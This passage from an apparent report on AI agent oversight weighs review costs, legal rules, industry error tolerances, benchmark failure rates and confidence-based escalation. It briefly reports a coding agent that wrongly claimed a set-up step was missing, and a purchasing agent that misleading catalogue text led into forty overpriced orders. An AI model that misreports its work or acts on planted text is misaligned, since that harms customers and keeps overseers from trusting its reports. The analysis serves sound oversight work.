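In the refund case, with a $2 review, a $40 loss per error, a 2% error rate and the authors' illustrative value of 1.5 for β, the expected harm h is $0.80 per refund. Full review and no review each cost $2.00 per refund, the latter because spreading errors multiply the $0.80 by 2.5. Reviewing half the refunds costs $1.70. With these figures, partial review is cheapest for any error rate between 1.25% and 5%. Below that range the agent can act alone, and above it a person should check every refund.

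The result is very sensitive to the ratio of harm to review cost. In Darapaneni and colleagues' low-stakes example, harm is a third of the review cost and the best autonomous share is given as 0.78. However, a ratio of one third gives a share of 0.67, and a share of 0.78 requires a ratio of 0.30. At a ratio of 0.8, the best share drops to 0.08. Darapaneni and colleagues call the model conceptual and say that nobody has estimated its parameters. It also assumes that review has a catch rate of 100%, so reviewed actions cause no harm. Its useful result is that partial review can be cheapest even when every action looks alike. In practice actions differ, and a firm would do better to check those that write records that many later actions use.

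They also suggest a ceiling on the total budget for controls, based on Gordon and Loeb's result that, under broad assumptions, the best investment in information security never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss. This ceiling does not fit a review with a fixed price and a fixed catch rate. At an error rate of 0.1%, unreviewed wires lose an average of $20 each, and a $15 review prevents $15.96 of that loss. The review is worth buying even though it costs 75% of the expected loss.

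The right amount of checking can also change during a task. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) models a supervisor who chooses how closely to check an agent's work and when to switch between directing it and letting it run. The running example is a recorded session in which a coding agent tried to open a file at the wrong location, although an earlier search had found the right one. Later it reported that a set-up step was missing from code it had already inspected, although the step was there. If early slips like these do predict later errors, the error rate e is higher after the first slip, so an agent could start a task below the break-even rate and finish above it.

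### Losses that a single average leaves out

The formula uses a single average loss, which the firm itself pays. The average can mislead when a few errors are far more expensive than the rest. Suppose 999 wrong refunds in 1,000 cost $40, and the other one also exposes a customer's data and costs $100,000. The true average is about $140, and the break-even rate is 1.9% instead of 7.1%. A firm that estimated the average from its last 200 wrong refunds would have an 82% chance of seeing none of the expensive kind. Even a correct average may be a poor guide for a small firm that could not survive the worst case. Safety engineers deal with this by setting a separate limit for the most severe failures. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. A firm could similarly keep an agent away from any tool whose worst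 outcome it cannot afford, whatever the average.

Some losses fall on people outside the firm. When an agent wrongly refuses to refund a $54 bottle, the customer loses $54 and the shop keeps it. If L counts only the shop's money, it could be negative, and reviewing refusals would never save the shop money. Darapaneni and colleagues describe such harm as an externality, meaning a cost to someone who had no part in the decision to use the agent. The usual remedies are liability and regulation. Liability works only if somebody can trace the harm to its cause, which they note requires a record of what the agent read, decided and did. A firm that wants its calculation to be fair can include the customer's loss in L.

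One fault can also produce many errors. In an invented case from the same book, a purchasing agent acts on misleading text in a supplier's catalogue and places forty overpriced orders before the monthly review. A clerk who misread the page would probably have made one bad order. The firm measures e before such a fault appears, so e doesn't account for these errors. Suppose an agent issues 5,000 refunds a day with 1% errors, well below the break-even rate, and the firm reviews none. If a faulty update raises the error rate to 10%, the firm loses about $20,000 a day until somebody notices. Checking 100 random refunds a day would cost $200, and the reviewer would catch about eight wrong ones on the first day of the fault, compared with one on a normal day. Sample checks can therefore be worth their cost even when, by the formula, full review would cost far more than it saves.

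Some harms have no market price, such as a wrongly closed account that leaves someone unable to work. The formula can still show how much weight a firm gives them. If a review costs $2 and catches 80% of errors, and 1% of closures are wrong, a firm that chooses not to review closures is acting as if each wrong one did less than about $250 of harm beyond the cost of fixing it. Seeing that figure may persuade the firm to review, but it does not settle whether money could make up for the harm.

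### Matching the person the agent replaces

Another standard is that the agent must do no worse than the person who does the job now, whatever the break-even rate. This standard takes into account that people make mistakes too. If staff send 0.3% of wires to the wrong account and an agent sends 0.1%, waiting to use the agent until it is nearly perfect means three times as many misdirected payments in the meantime.

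Economists would add the cost of the work itself. Alpay and Alpay (2025), in *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency*, compare an agent with a chatbot and derive the reliability at which the agent becomes the better choice:

R(agent) ≥ R(chatbot) + K / C,

where C is the average cost of a failure and K is the extra cost of the agent in time and interruptions. If the agent saves time, K is negative and the agent can be less reliable than the alternative and still be preferable. The result is a derivation, and the adoption data they analyse to test their wider framework are largely synthetic. They also suggest using a low estimate of C, to be cautious. That is cautious only when the agent is slower. When it saves time, a low estimate of C makes the requirement too lenient, and a careful firm should use a high one.

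The same comparison can be made between an agent and an employee. Suppose an employee processes $40 refunds for $6 each and gets 2% wrong, while an agent charges $0.50 each. Counting both the work and the errors, the agent is cheaper until its error rate passes 15.75%, nearly eight times the employee's rate, though many customers would object to that many errors. At an error rate of 10%, a refund costs $6.80 with the employee, $4.50 with the agent alone, and $3.70 with the agent and a reviewer. So a comparison with the employee can show that an agent is worth using, but the firm still needs the break-even rate to decide whether to check the agent's work.

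For wire transfers, matching a person's error rate can be too weak a standard. A clerk who gets 0.3% of wires wrong is also above the 0.094% break-even rate, so the clerk's wires need a second person's approval. A fair comparison would measure the agent against the clerk and approver together. Firms that compare an agent with a lone employee, then remove the checks on that employee's work, may end up with more errors than before.

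Agents and people with the same average performance can also make different kinds of mistake. Twenty clerks are unlikely to misread the same policy clause in the same week, but twenty copies of one agent may well do so. An agent may also make mistakes that no clerk would, and colleagues used to human slips may not look for them. Another objection is that a person can explain a decision, answer for it and learn from a complaint. Equal performance does not replace that accountability, and for some decisions the law does not accept it as a substitute.

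These objections count against using the human error rate as the only test. It is still a reasonable minimum for most work, provided that the firm compares whole arrangements, takes the severity of errors into account, and has measured how often its own staff make mistakes.

### What the law requires at any error rate

In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts some decisions however accurate they are. According to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), it applies only when a decision is about a person, rests solely on automated processing, and has legal or similarly significant effects. Cancelling someone's contract is a legal effect. The regulation gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a similarly significant one. Refunding a $54 bottle would probably not qualify, but closing the account of a trader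 who sells through the shop might.

Article 22 still applies if a person approves every decision without looking. EU data protection authorities say that human involvement must be meaningful and "not a token review". A firm also cannot avoid the rule by buying the score from another company. In its 2023 SCHUFA ruling, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender that receives it draws strongly on it. The same reasoning could apply to an agent that scores cases for a person to approve, if that person nearly always follows the score.

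A firm may still fully automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. A firm relying on contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Darapaneni and colleagues treat Article 22 as a constraint that sets the autonomous share to zero for these decisions regardless of cost. That is right by default but too strict where one of these exceptions applies, because the firm may then let the agent decide and keep people available to handle challenges.

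Uber's recent fine shows that a low error rate may not make it legal for a system to act without human review. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined the company €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator that worked on the case, the Dutch authority classed these as automated decisions because no person took part in them and drivers lost their income while blocked. On that reasoning, even a correct deactivation would have counted as an automated decision. Uber disputes the findings and says that it will appeal and that its policies include human reviews, according to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

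These rules may change. The authorities read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody complains. The European Commission has tried to change that reading, but the proposed GDPR amendments are not yet law. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reported in October 2026 that the European Parliament had not yet adopted its position. As Rijo notes, the UK has already changed its rules. Since February 2026 it has allowed significant automated decisions with safeguards, except where they involve especially sensitive data such as health. California's rules on automated decisions apply from January 2027.

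Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight rather than setting an acceptable error rate. It applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, including many that firms use to hire or manage workers or to judge creditworthiness. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they run. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too readily, override its output and stop it. The oversight measures must suit the system's risk, autonomy and context, but a person does not have to approve every action.

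The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law adopted on 29 June 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date covers listed uses such as hiring and credit, and the later one covers AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates, such as machinery. Software that decides whether to suspend drivers would probably count as managing workers, so a platform that used an agent for this would have to comply with Article 14 from December 2027. Article 22 already applies to it.

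## Error tolerances in customer service, finance and operations

The break-even formula gives a firm the error rate it can tolerate, given its own costs. Organisations that did this kind of work long before AI agents existed have set limits on errors or measured how often people make them, and a firm can compare its rate with theirs. The comparison is difficult because these organisations count different things. A payments network counts returned debits, a software team counts minutes of downtime, and an aircraft regulator counts failures per flight hour. A shop may barely notice if 1% of its refunds are wrong, but if its website is down 1% of the time, customers can't use it for more than seven hours a month.

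### Customer service

Contact centres usually score a sample of conversations and separate critical errors, such as a wrong refund or a skipped identity check, from minor ones, such as a curt greeting. *HPMT OD Student Takeaway Manual DRAFT*, training material from the contact-centre standards company COPC, covers defining errors by criticality, sampling conversations and COPC's benchmarks for critical accuracy. Those benchmarks bind only the centres that adopt them, and no regulator appears to set a general limit on how often a support worker may give a wrong answer.

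When regulators set numerical standards for call centres, the standards tend to cover how easily callers can get through. US rules require private Medicare health plans to answer 80% of calls within 30 seconds and disconnect no more than 5%. The same provision sets no similar limit on wrong answers.

Measurements of human error in customer service are scarce, and some show high error rates. In 2004 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, placed 420 test calls to Medicare's public helpline. Staff answered 61% of the questions accurately and 29% inaccurately, and the other 10% of calls produced no answer. In a companion test of the lines that doctors' offices use for billing-policy questions, only 4% of 300 answers were both correct and complete. These results are more than 20 years old and concern an unusually complicated insurance scheme,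 so a shop's returns desk probably does much better. They still give a firm good reason to measure its own staff's accuracy before assuming it is high.

Firms rarely publish the accuracy they require from automated service. McDonald's is a partial exception, as it disclosed how accurate one system was but not what accuracy would have been enough. In 2021 its chief executive said that the voice-ordering system it was testing at some drive-throughs got about 85% of orders right and that staff had to step in on about a fifth. The pilot ended after mixed results and repeated ordering errors. *The Stochastic Gap* (Pal and Bhattacharya, 2026), a study of how much autonomy a firm's own records can justify, cites the pilot's end as evidence that reliability decides whether such systems survive.

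A company can be held liable for a single wrong answer from its chatbot. A passenger asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot told him he could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after the trip. The airline's policy did not allow refunds after travel, and it refused the claim. In 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

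Air Canada argued that the passenger should have checked the information elsewhere. As Rabanser and colleagues recount, it also argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and that the airline was not responsible for it. The tribunal rejected both arguments and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot.

A 99% accuracy rate would not have disproved this passenger's claim, though it might have been relevant to whether the airline took reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, which the tribunal found it had not. The decision does not bind other courts and the sum was small, but a firm that uses the break-even formula should include such claims in L, the loss from a wrong action. If a chatbot answers 100,000 policy questions a year, gets 0.5% wrong, and one wrong answer in ten leads to a C$800 payout, the payouts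 alone come to C$40,000 a year.

### Payments, invoices and reconciliation

Payment networks publish some of the clearest tolerances. Nacha, which writes the rules for the US network that carries payroll deposits and direct debits, expects firms that collect money by direct debit to keep the share that customers' banks return as unauthorised below 0.5%. The level is 3% for debits returned because the account is closed, does not exist or has the wrong number, and 15% for returns of every kind. A firm that exceeds the 3% or 15% level faces an inquiry rather than an automatic penalty. Nacha's levels are higher for less harmful errors. A debit to a closed account bounces and costs little, while an unauthorised one takes a customer's money.

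In SNAP, the US food-assistance programme, state agencies decide how much each household receives. Federal reviewers measure the payment error rate, which is the sum of overpayments and underpayments as a share of the value of benefits. It was 10.93% in fiscal 2024. Under a 2025 law, states with a rate of 6% or more will have to pay part of the benefits themselves from fiscal 2028. The errors include applicants' mistakes as well as caseworkers', so the rate does not measure staff accuracy alone. Even so, a large payment system run by people can have an error rate above 10%, which the government that funds it considers too high.

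An error tolerance based on the share of cases can differ greatly from one based on the share of money. If an agency overpays 50 of 1,000 households by a tenth of their benefit, 5% of cases are wrong but only about 0.5% of the money is. If an agent made a few very large mistakes, the share of money in error would be larger than the share of cases.

There seems to be no published error tolerance for ordinary invoices that applies across firms. Accounting software commonly lets each firm set a matching tolerance, so the software pays an invoice automatically if the price is within, say, 2% of the purchase order. This limits the size of the mismatch a firm will overlook, not how often it pays the wrong amount. Reconciliation, which means matching a firm's own records against its bank's, has no general figure either. Auditors apply a rough test to the accounts as a whole. The US Securities and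 Exchange Commission's staff accept 5% as a starting point for judging whether a misstatement matters to investors, but warn against relying on it alone, since a smaller error may hide a loss or an illegal payment.

General estimates of human error can fill part of the gap. HEART, a method that the engineer Jeremy Williams developed in the 1980s for assessing industrial plants, assigns a nominal error rate to each broad kind of task. The rate is 2% for routine, highly practised, rapid work that takes little skill, 9% for simple work done in a hurry or with little attention, and 0.3% for changing a system's state by following a procedure with some checking. An assessor then raises these rates for conditions such as time pressure. Keying invoices is probably closest to the 2% category, though the rates are not specific to any accounts department.

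### Untouched cases and correct cases

Finance teams often report a straight-through processing rate, the share of transactions that software completes without a person. It is the same quantity as an agent's autonomous share and is easy to mistake for accuracy.

Suppose a firm receives 10,000 invoices a month. Its software pays 8,500 of them without human review, a straight-through rate of 85%, and 170 of those payments (2%) are wrong. The firm then loosens its matching tolerance, and the software pays 9,200 invoices without review, of which 460 (5%) are wrong. The straight-through rate has risen to 92%, so a manager who sees only that figure would call the change a success, even though the number of wrong automatic payments has nearly tripled.

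Pal and Bhattacharya measure the share of cases an agent would complete without handing any step to a person, and separately the share it would complete that way while also choosing every step correctly. They used a multinational company's purchase-to-pay log, which records each step from ordering goods to paying for them and covers 251,734 cases and about 1.6 million events. They built a simple simulated agent from the earlier cases, which picks the most common next step, and tested it on the later ones.

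Even the stricter measure counts a step as correct if it matches what the company's staff and systems did next, so the agent gets credit for repeating their mistakes. Most tests built from company records have this problem. To learn how many payments were wrong, someone has to check a sample against contracts, deliveries and bank records.

Finance also lacks a shared standard for AI agents. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft from the benchmarking organisation MLCommons, report that there is no published standard for stating what a deployed agent may do, how independently, and within what limits. In April 2026 the US banking agencies placed generative and agentic AI outside their guidance on model risk. The draft proposes a document for each deployed agent listing its permitted actions, its controls and the evidence that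 those controls work.

That draft document uses floors, which are conditions the agent must meet whatever its average score. For an agent that sorts alerts about possible money laundering, the example floors include never trying to file a report or close a case, and never inventing facts in a draft. The document gives no acceptable rate for ordinary errors and leaves each institution to set its minimum results before testing. The document's example claims expire after a month, or sooner if the model, its tools or its controls change materially, so an accepted error rate in finance may need an expiry date as well as a unit.

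### Card fraud, where frequent false alarms are acceptable

Card-fraud software seems to show that decisions can go unreviewed without being highly accurate. It has long approved or declined payments in a fraction of a second, with nobody checking first, and it is often wrong when it declines one. Wedge, Kanter and colleagues (2018) cite estimates that only one in five transactions flagged as fraud is fraudulent, and that about one customer in six had a valid payment declined in the previous year. Hsu and colleagues use real-time card-fraud decisions as their example of the highest level of autonomy, at which a system acts without approval inside limits that software enforces and a person hears about it afterwards.

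An invented example shows why a bank accepts this. Out of a million payments, 1,000 are fraudulent, averaging €100 each. The software blocks 3,500 payments, 700 of them fraudulent and 2,800 genuine. Each wrongly blocked payment costs the bank €5 in lost fees and customer service. The bank could report the software's performance in several ways.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of blocked payments that were genuine | 80% |
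| Share of genuine payments blocked | 0.28% |
| Share of fraud that got through | 30% |
| Wrong decisions out of all payments | 0.31% |
| Wrong decisions with no software at all | 0.10% |
| Loss with the software | €44,000 |
| Loss with no software | €100,000 |

The software triples the number of wrong decisions but cuts losses by more than half, because a missed fraud costs 20 times as much as a false alarm. If a person's review of each alarm cost €5, the same as a false alarm, the bank could never save money by reviewing alarms before blocking payments. There is also no time for a review while the customer is at the till.

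The error is also easy to reverse. The bank can message the cardholder to ask whether the payment was genuine, and she can confirm it and try again. She does the reviewer's job after the event, at almost no cost to the bank, and she knows whether she made the payment. Hsu and colleagues grade actions by reversibility. They classify blocking a card as partially reversible and releasing a wire as irreversible, the next class up.

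The EU has published limits for a different error, fraud that gets through. Its 2018 technical rules on payment authentication let a provider skip the customer's extra identity check, such as a code sent to their phone, on an online card payment that its software rates as low-risk. To qualify, the provider must keep its fraud rate, measured by value over a rolling 90 days, within 0.13% for payments up to €100, 0.06% up to €250 and 0.01% up to €500. A provider that exceeds its limit for two quarters in a row has to stop using the exemption. Few published rules come closer to what a firm needs for an AI agent, since this one allows action without a check based on the error rate measured over a set period and the amount at stake, and withdraws that permission if the rate gets worse.

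The tolerance for false alarms does not extend to harsher actions by the same software. A declined payment may embarrass a customer or, at worst, strand a traveller for an evening. A customer whose account is closed may miss her rent, which the bank cannot fix with a text message.

Fraud systems also choose among only a few responses to a payment that somebody else has started, whereas a language-model support agent may pick the customer, the order, the amount and the card to credit. The case for letting software act despite many errors is strongest when every possible error is known and costs little, as with fraud systems.

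### Uptime, error budgets and software changes

Teams that run online services decide in advance how much failure to accept. A target of 99.9% availability allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month, and a target of 99.99% allows a little over four minutes. If a team measures availability by requests instead of time, a 99.9% target allows 10,000 failures in every 10 million requests.

Google's engineers call this allowance an error budget in their 2016 book *Site Reliability Engineering*. Developers may release new features while some of the budget remains. Once outages have used it up, they pause releases and work on stability until the service is back within its target. The book argues that "100% is the wrong reliability target for basically everything", with pacemakers and anti-lock brakes as exceptions. Users cannot notice the last fraction of a percent, it reasons, and achieving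 it delays other work.

A team can use an error budget to set an agent's error tolerance. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 changes a month to a live service with a 99.9% availability target, and each wrong change takes the service down for ten minutes. If the team gives the agent a quarter of the monthly error budget, or about 11 minutes of downtime, the agent can make roughly one wrong change a month, an error rate of about 0.1%. If automatic monitoring undoes a bad change within one minute, recovery is ten times faster and the tolerable error rate is ten times higher, about 1.1%.

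Software changes fail much more often than 0.1% of the time. DORA, a Google research programme that surveys software teams, measures the change failure rate, the share of releases that cause a problem needing an immediate fix or reversal. In its 2024 report, the strongest group of teams had a rate of 5% and the weakest 40%. The second-strongest group had a higher rate (20%) than the group below it (10%) because teams are also ranked on speed. These rates are the teams' own estimates, not limits that anyone has set. The strongest teams probably accept one failure in 20 because they typically recover from a failed release in under an hour.

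Google's *Site Reliability Engineering* attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes in a running system, so an agent that makes such changes risks causing outages. A 5% failure rate is tolerable for releases that reach a few users first and that the team can reverse, but it would be reckless for deleting data.

### The far end: aircraft and industrial protection

Safety engineering has much stricter limits, which writers on AI often repeat without their units. Under US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance, a failure condition that could destroy an aircraft should have an average probability of about one in a billion per flight hour or less. This limit applies to each such condition separately, not to the aircraft as a whole.

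European guidance on the same rule explains how regulators arrived at the number. Past experience suggested about one serious accident per million flight hours, with aircraft systems responsible for about a tenth of them. A new design should do no worse, so all its systems together may cause no more than one serious accident per 10 million flight hours. The regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions, a figure they called arbitrary. Dividing the allowance equally among these conditions gives each one a limit of one in a billion flight hours.

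DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, requires more rigorous development and testing as the consequences of a failure get worse. Aviation does not apply the figure of one failure per billion hours directly to software errors, because the available methods cannot estimate such low error rates with enough confidence. A firm therefore cannot claim that aviation has shown its software to fail less than once in a billion hours.

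IEC 61508, an international standard for industrial safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels. For a protection system that operates only occasionally, such as an emergency shutdown valve, the highest level, SIL 4, allows between one dangerous failure in 100,000 demands and one in 10,000. Rabanser and colleagues give the SIL 4 requirement as a probability of dangerous failure below one in 100,000, which is the strict end of that range and not its limit. For a system in continuous use, SIL 4 allows one to ten dangerous failures per billion hours. The lowest level, SIL 1, allows up to one dangerous failure in ten demands, so a safety standard does not always require extreme reliability.

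### Tolerances beside benchmark results

The closest public results for this kind of office work come from Thinkingbox-Bench. The table uses the single-attempt failure rate (one minus pass^1) of the best model that Li and colleagues tested in the most similar domain. Kimi K3 had the lowest failure rate on retail support, at 17.8%, and Claude Opus 5 had the lowest on the digital bank's internal IT support, at 29.4%, and on car insurance, at 34.2%. The last column divides the failure rate by the tolerance.

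| Work | Error tolerance or accepted rate | Nearest benchmark failure rate | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to customers | No general figure published | 17.8% of retail support attempts | None |
| Direct debits to wrong or closed accounts | 3% of debits (Nacha) | 17.8% of retail support attempts | 5.9 |
| Unauthorised direct debits | 0.5% of debits (Nacha) | 17.8% of retail support attempts | 36 |
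| Food-assistance payments | Under 6% of value (US law, from fiscal 2028) | 34.2% of car insurance attempts | 5.7 |
| Invoice payment and reconciliation | No general figure published | No close match | None |
| Undetected card fraud, payments up to €100 | 0.13% of value (EU rules) | No close match | None |
| Software releases | 5% of releases (measured in DORA's strongest group) | 29.4% of IT support attempts | 5.9 |
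| Online service at 99.9% | 0.1% of requests | 29.4% of IT support attempts | 290 |
| Industrial protection, SIL 4 | 0.01% of demands | 29.4% of IT support attempts | 2,900 |
| Catastrophic aircraft system failure | About one per billion flight hours, per condition | No benchmark counts hours | None |

The smallest factors, about six, come from work where errors are easy to reverse or where people already make many. The largest come from settings where nobody proposes to let a support agent act alone. An agent would have to fail about 36 times less often than Kimi K3 did on the retail tasks to reach Nacha's level for unauthorised debits, if the two rates measured the same thing.

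The benchmark counts every kind of failure, whereas an error tolerance usually covers one. If an agent never cancels an order that a customer asked it to cancel, the attempt fails, but nobody's bank account is debited without authorisation. Li and colleagues sort failed attempts by their most visible fault. On average across 14 models, the agent looked up the right information and then changed nothing in 2.9% of failed attempts, and made a change that went through but left the records wrong in 10.3%. That second share ranged from about 2% for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra to 27.8% for the older o3-pro. It understates how often agents leave wrong records, because failures that also involved an uncorrected tool error went into a different category. A firm therefore cannot estimate wrong payments by multiplying the benchmark's failure rate by 10.3%.

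### Why the factor is not the gap in production

Benchmark tasks are chosen deliberately, not sampled from real traffic. Thinkingbox-Bench has roughly 100 tasks in each of its five domains, and an agent's score depends heavily on the domain. Claude Opus 5 passed 80.7% of retail attempts and 50.0% of hotel-booking attempts. The older Claude Opus 4.6 passed 68.6% in retail and 8.3% in car insurance. Li and colleagues suggest that models may be more familiar with standard shopping procedures. The retail policy is also the shortest of the five, at 945 words against 3,684 for hotel bookings, and retail tasks need half as many actions on average as booking tasks. A hotel chain that relied on the retail score would badly overestimate its agent.

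Real traffic may also be much easier than the benchmark. Suppose 80% of a shop's conversations are simple questions about where an order is, and the agent gets 1% of them wrong. If the other 20% are as hard as the benchmark's retail tasks, the agent fails 17.8% of those. Its overall failure rate is then about 4.4%, which is 1.5 times a 3% tolerance, compared with 5.9 times if all conversations were as hard as the benchmark.

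A benchmark can also overstate how reliable an agent will be in real work. Real customers change their minds and get angry, unlike the benchmark's simulated ones, and real work includes rare cases. In the purchase-to-pay log that Pal and Bhattacharya studied, which has 1.6 million events, they described each decision by the type of item, its value and whether a person or a system was acting. About 1.7% of decisions were of a kind that occurred fewer than 50 times, and about 12.5% were of a kind that occurred fewer than 1,000 times. A benchmark with 100 tasks per domain cannot contain many of these rare cases.

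Some answer keys are wrong. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because Cuadron and colleagues (2025) had found errors in the other 24, such as incorrect expected outcomes and ambiguous instructions. Every model was markedly more accurate on the 26 clean tasks than on the full set. Agents' stated confidence also matched their results better, since a confident, correct agent looks overconfident when the key is wrong. Consistency did not reliably improve, which makes sense because an agent that gives the same correct answer five times is consistent even if all five are marked wrong.

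Faults like these matter most when the tolerance is strict. If 5% of a benchmark's answer keys are wrong, a perfect agent is marked as failing 5% of its tasks, which is ten times a tolerance of 0.5%.

Thinkingbox-Bench is probably cleaner. Li and colleagues ran the tasks before publication, removed ambiguous ones and required each to have at least one valid solution. Kimi K3 passed all but 31 of the 507 tasks at least once in 20 attempts, so no more than about 6% of the tasks can be impossible. It also passed at least 75 of the 106 tasks that Claude Opus 5 never passed, so most of Claude Opus 5's repeated failures come from the model or the way it reads the policy rather than from impossible tasks. This check is only partial, because a model can occasionally match a wrong answer key by making the same mistake as the person who wrote it.

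A deployed agent also has controls around it that a benchmark may lack. Pal and Bhattacharya describe company workflows as nearly deterministic by design, because approval rules, validation checks and the separation of duties between staff stop most departures from the expected path. Hsu and colleagues list 55 such controls, including caps on the value, number and speed of transactions, credentials that expire, and a requirement that two parties authorise an action. If checks like these rejected half the errors in the shop with the 4.4% failure rate, errors would get through in about 2.2% of cases, which is below the 3% tolerance even though the agent is no better. Staff would have to spend time on the rejected cases.

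Validation rules catch only errors that break a condition software can check. They will stop a refund to a card that is not on the customer's profile, but not a refund for the blue bottle when the customer returned the green one at the same price. Each firm therefore has to measure what share of its agent's errors its existing rules would catch, for example by running the agent against a copy of its live systems and counting how many wrong actions get through.

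### Wrong charges and refunds

The kind of error matters as much as the total when a firm chooses its controls. Rabanser and colleagues analysed whole airline customer service conversations as well as final records, since an agent can reach the right outcome after skipping an identity check. They checked whether the agent made unauthorised changes, charged or refunded the wrong amount, failed to verify who the customer was, or let the customer talk it out of a policy. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all 15 models, which they suggest is because exact arithmetic in transactions is difficult. They do not report a rate that a firm could compare with Nacha's 0.5%.

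The finding has two limits. The instructions to the language model that judged the conversations mention refunds larger than the customer paid, credits of the wrong value and incorrect charges, but not refunds that are too small or wrongly refused, so the count may miss errors that cost the customer rather than the airline. Airline tasks also involve money more often than most office work does, which gives an agent more chances to get an amount wrong.

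The judge rated the severity of each error from 0 to 10, and its instructions described 6 to 8 as high, with exposure of personal data as an example. When calculating their harm score, however, the researchers counted ratings above 5.5 and up to 8 as medium and gave them half the weight of high-severity errors. Their conclusion that most violations were low to moderate in severity depends partly on that choice.

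Firms can use ordinary code to check the amounts an agent enters. The payment system has a record of what the customer paid, so it can refuse any larger refund. It can also calculate a cancellation fee or baggage charge from the booking and reject an agent's figure that differs. The airline booking tool in τ-bench has no such check on paid bags, but it could compare their number with the passenger's fare class and membership level and block wrong charges before anyone pays them. These checks cost far less than human review, and they leave reviewers with the cases where the amount is right but the customer should not have received it.

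## Sending only the doubtful cases to a person

An agent that makes several times as many errors as a firm can accept may still be usable if the firm can identify the cases the agent is likely to get wrong and send them to staff. This is called escalation. How much it helps depends on how well the firm identifies those cases and how often staff get them right.

### The reliability of agent and staff together

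Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, a paper from the AI data company Scale AI, calculate the reliability of the whole system as

system reliability = (1 − r) × a + r × h,

where r is the share of cases that go to a person, a is the accepted-case accuracy (the agent's success rate on the cases it keeps) and h is the share of escalated cases that end up right.

Suppose an agent handles 80% of cases itself and gets 99.5% of them right, and staff get 95% of the other 20% right. The system's reliability is 0.8 × 0.995 + 0.2 × 0.95, or 98.6%. This misses a 99% target, mainly because of staff errors. Out of 1,000 cases, the agent gets four of its 800 wrong and staff get ten of their 200 wrong. Even if the agent made no mistakes on its own cases, the system would only just reach 99%. With the agent's current accuracy, staff would have to get 97% of their cases right to meet the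 target.

Staff may still be more accurate than the agent would be on the escalated cases, because those are the harder ones. If the agent would get 96% of all 1,000 cases right on its own, 36 of its 40 errors would be among the 200 it escalates, so it would get only 82% of those right. Staff get 10 of the 200 wrong, so escalation cuts the total from 40 errors to 14. If the firm sent staff 200 random cases instead, the system would get 95.8% right, slightly worse than the agent alone. Escalating a case improves reliability only when a person is more likely than the agent to get that case right.

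The value of h depends on what the person does. If they work the case from scratch, h is their own accuracy. When they only approve or reject the agent's proposal, it depends on how many of the agent's errors they catch. If reviewers catch 80% of the 36 wrong proposals and never reject a correct one, about seven errors remain, h is 96.4% and the system reaches 98.9%. A firm should measure h on escalated cases, because staff accuracy on ordinary work will probably be higher. Chatrath and colleagues note that h can also change with the firm's choice of which cases to escalate. Reviewers' lapses can lower it too.

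### Fixed rules

The simplest trigger for review is a rule based on the type of action or the amount, as in selective approval. Such a rule selects cases by how much harm an error would do, regardless of how likely an error is. In the invented shop, the $100 limit saves a lot of money but raises the share of refunds handled correctly only from 95% to 95.4%.

If an agent fails predictably on certain types of case in testing, a rule can also send those types to staff. The rule won't catch failures that the tests missed or that happen at random, so a firm also needs triggers that respond to the individual case.

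### Stated confidence

One such trigger is the agent's own confidence. The firm asks the agent how sure it is, as a percentage, and sends any case below a threshold to a person. Two properties of these percentages matter, and the percentages can have one without the other.

Calibration is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, so a well-calibrated agent succeeds on 80% of the cases where it states 80% confidence. Rabanser and colleagues measure calibration by grouping runs with similar confidence, taking the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group, and subtracting the weighted average gap from 1. Discrimination is how well confidence separates the cases an agent gets right from those it gets wrong. They measure discrimination as the share of success-failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence. A discrimination score of 1 is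 perfect, and random confidence values would score about 0.5.

Suppose a modest agent and an overconfident agent each get 90% of cases right. The modest agent always states 90% confidence, so it is perfectly calibrated, but the firm can't use its confidence to choose which cases to escalate. The overconfident agent states 99% on every case it gets right and 95% on every case it gets wrong. It is badly calibrated, since it is always wrong when it states 95%, but if the firm escalated every case below 97%, staff would review all of its errors and nothing else.

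Routing therefore depends on discrimination. Calibration matters when a firm wants to read the agent's stated confidence as a probability. For the $40 refund, which has a break-even error rate of 7.1%, the firm could send the refund to a person whenever a well-calibrated agent is less than about 93% sure. If the agent is poorly calibrated, the firm has to set the threshold using past cases with known outcomes.

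A combined score can hide the difference. Both imaginary agents get 0.91 on the Brier score, which Rabanser and colleagues use to summarize predictability. The score is 1 minus the average squared gap between stated confidence and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure).

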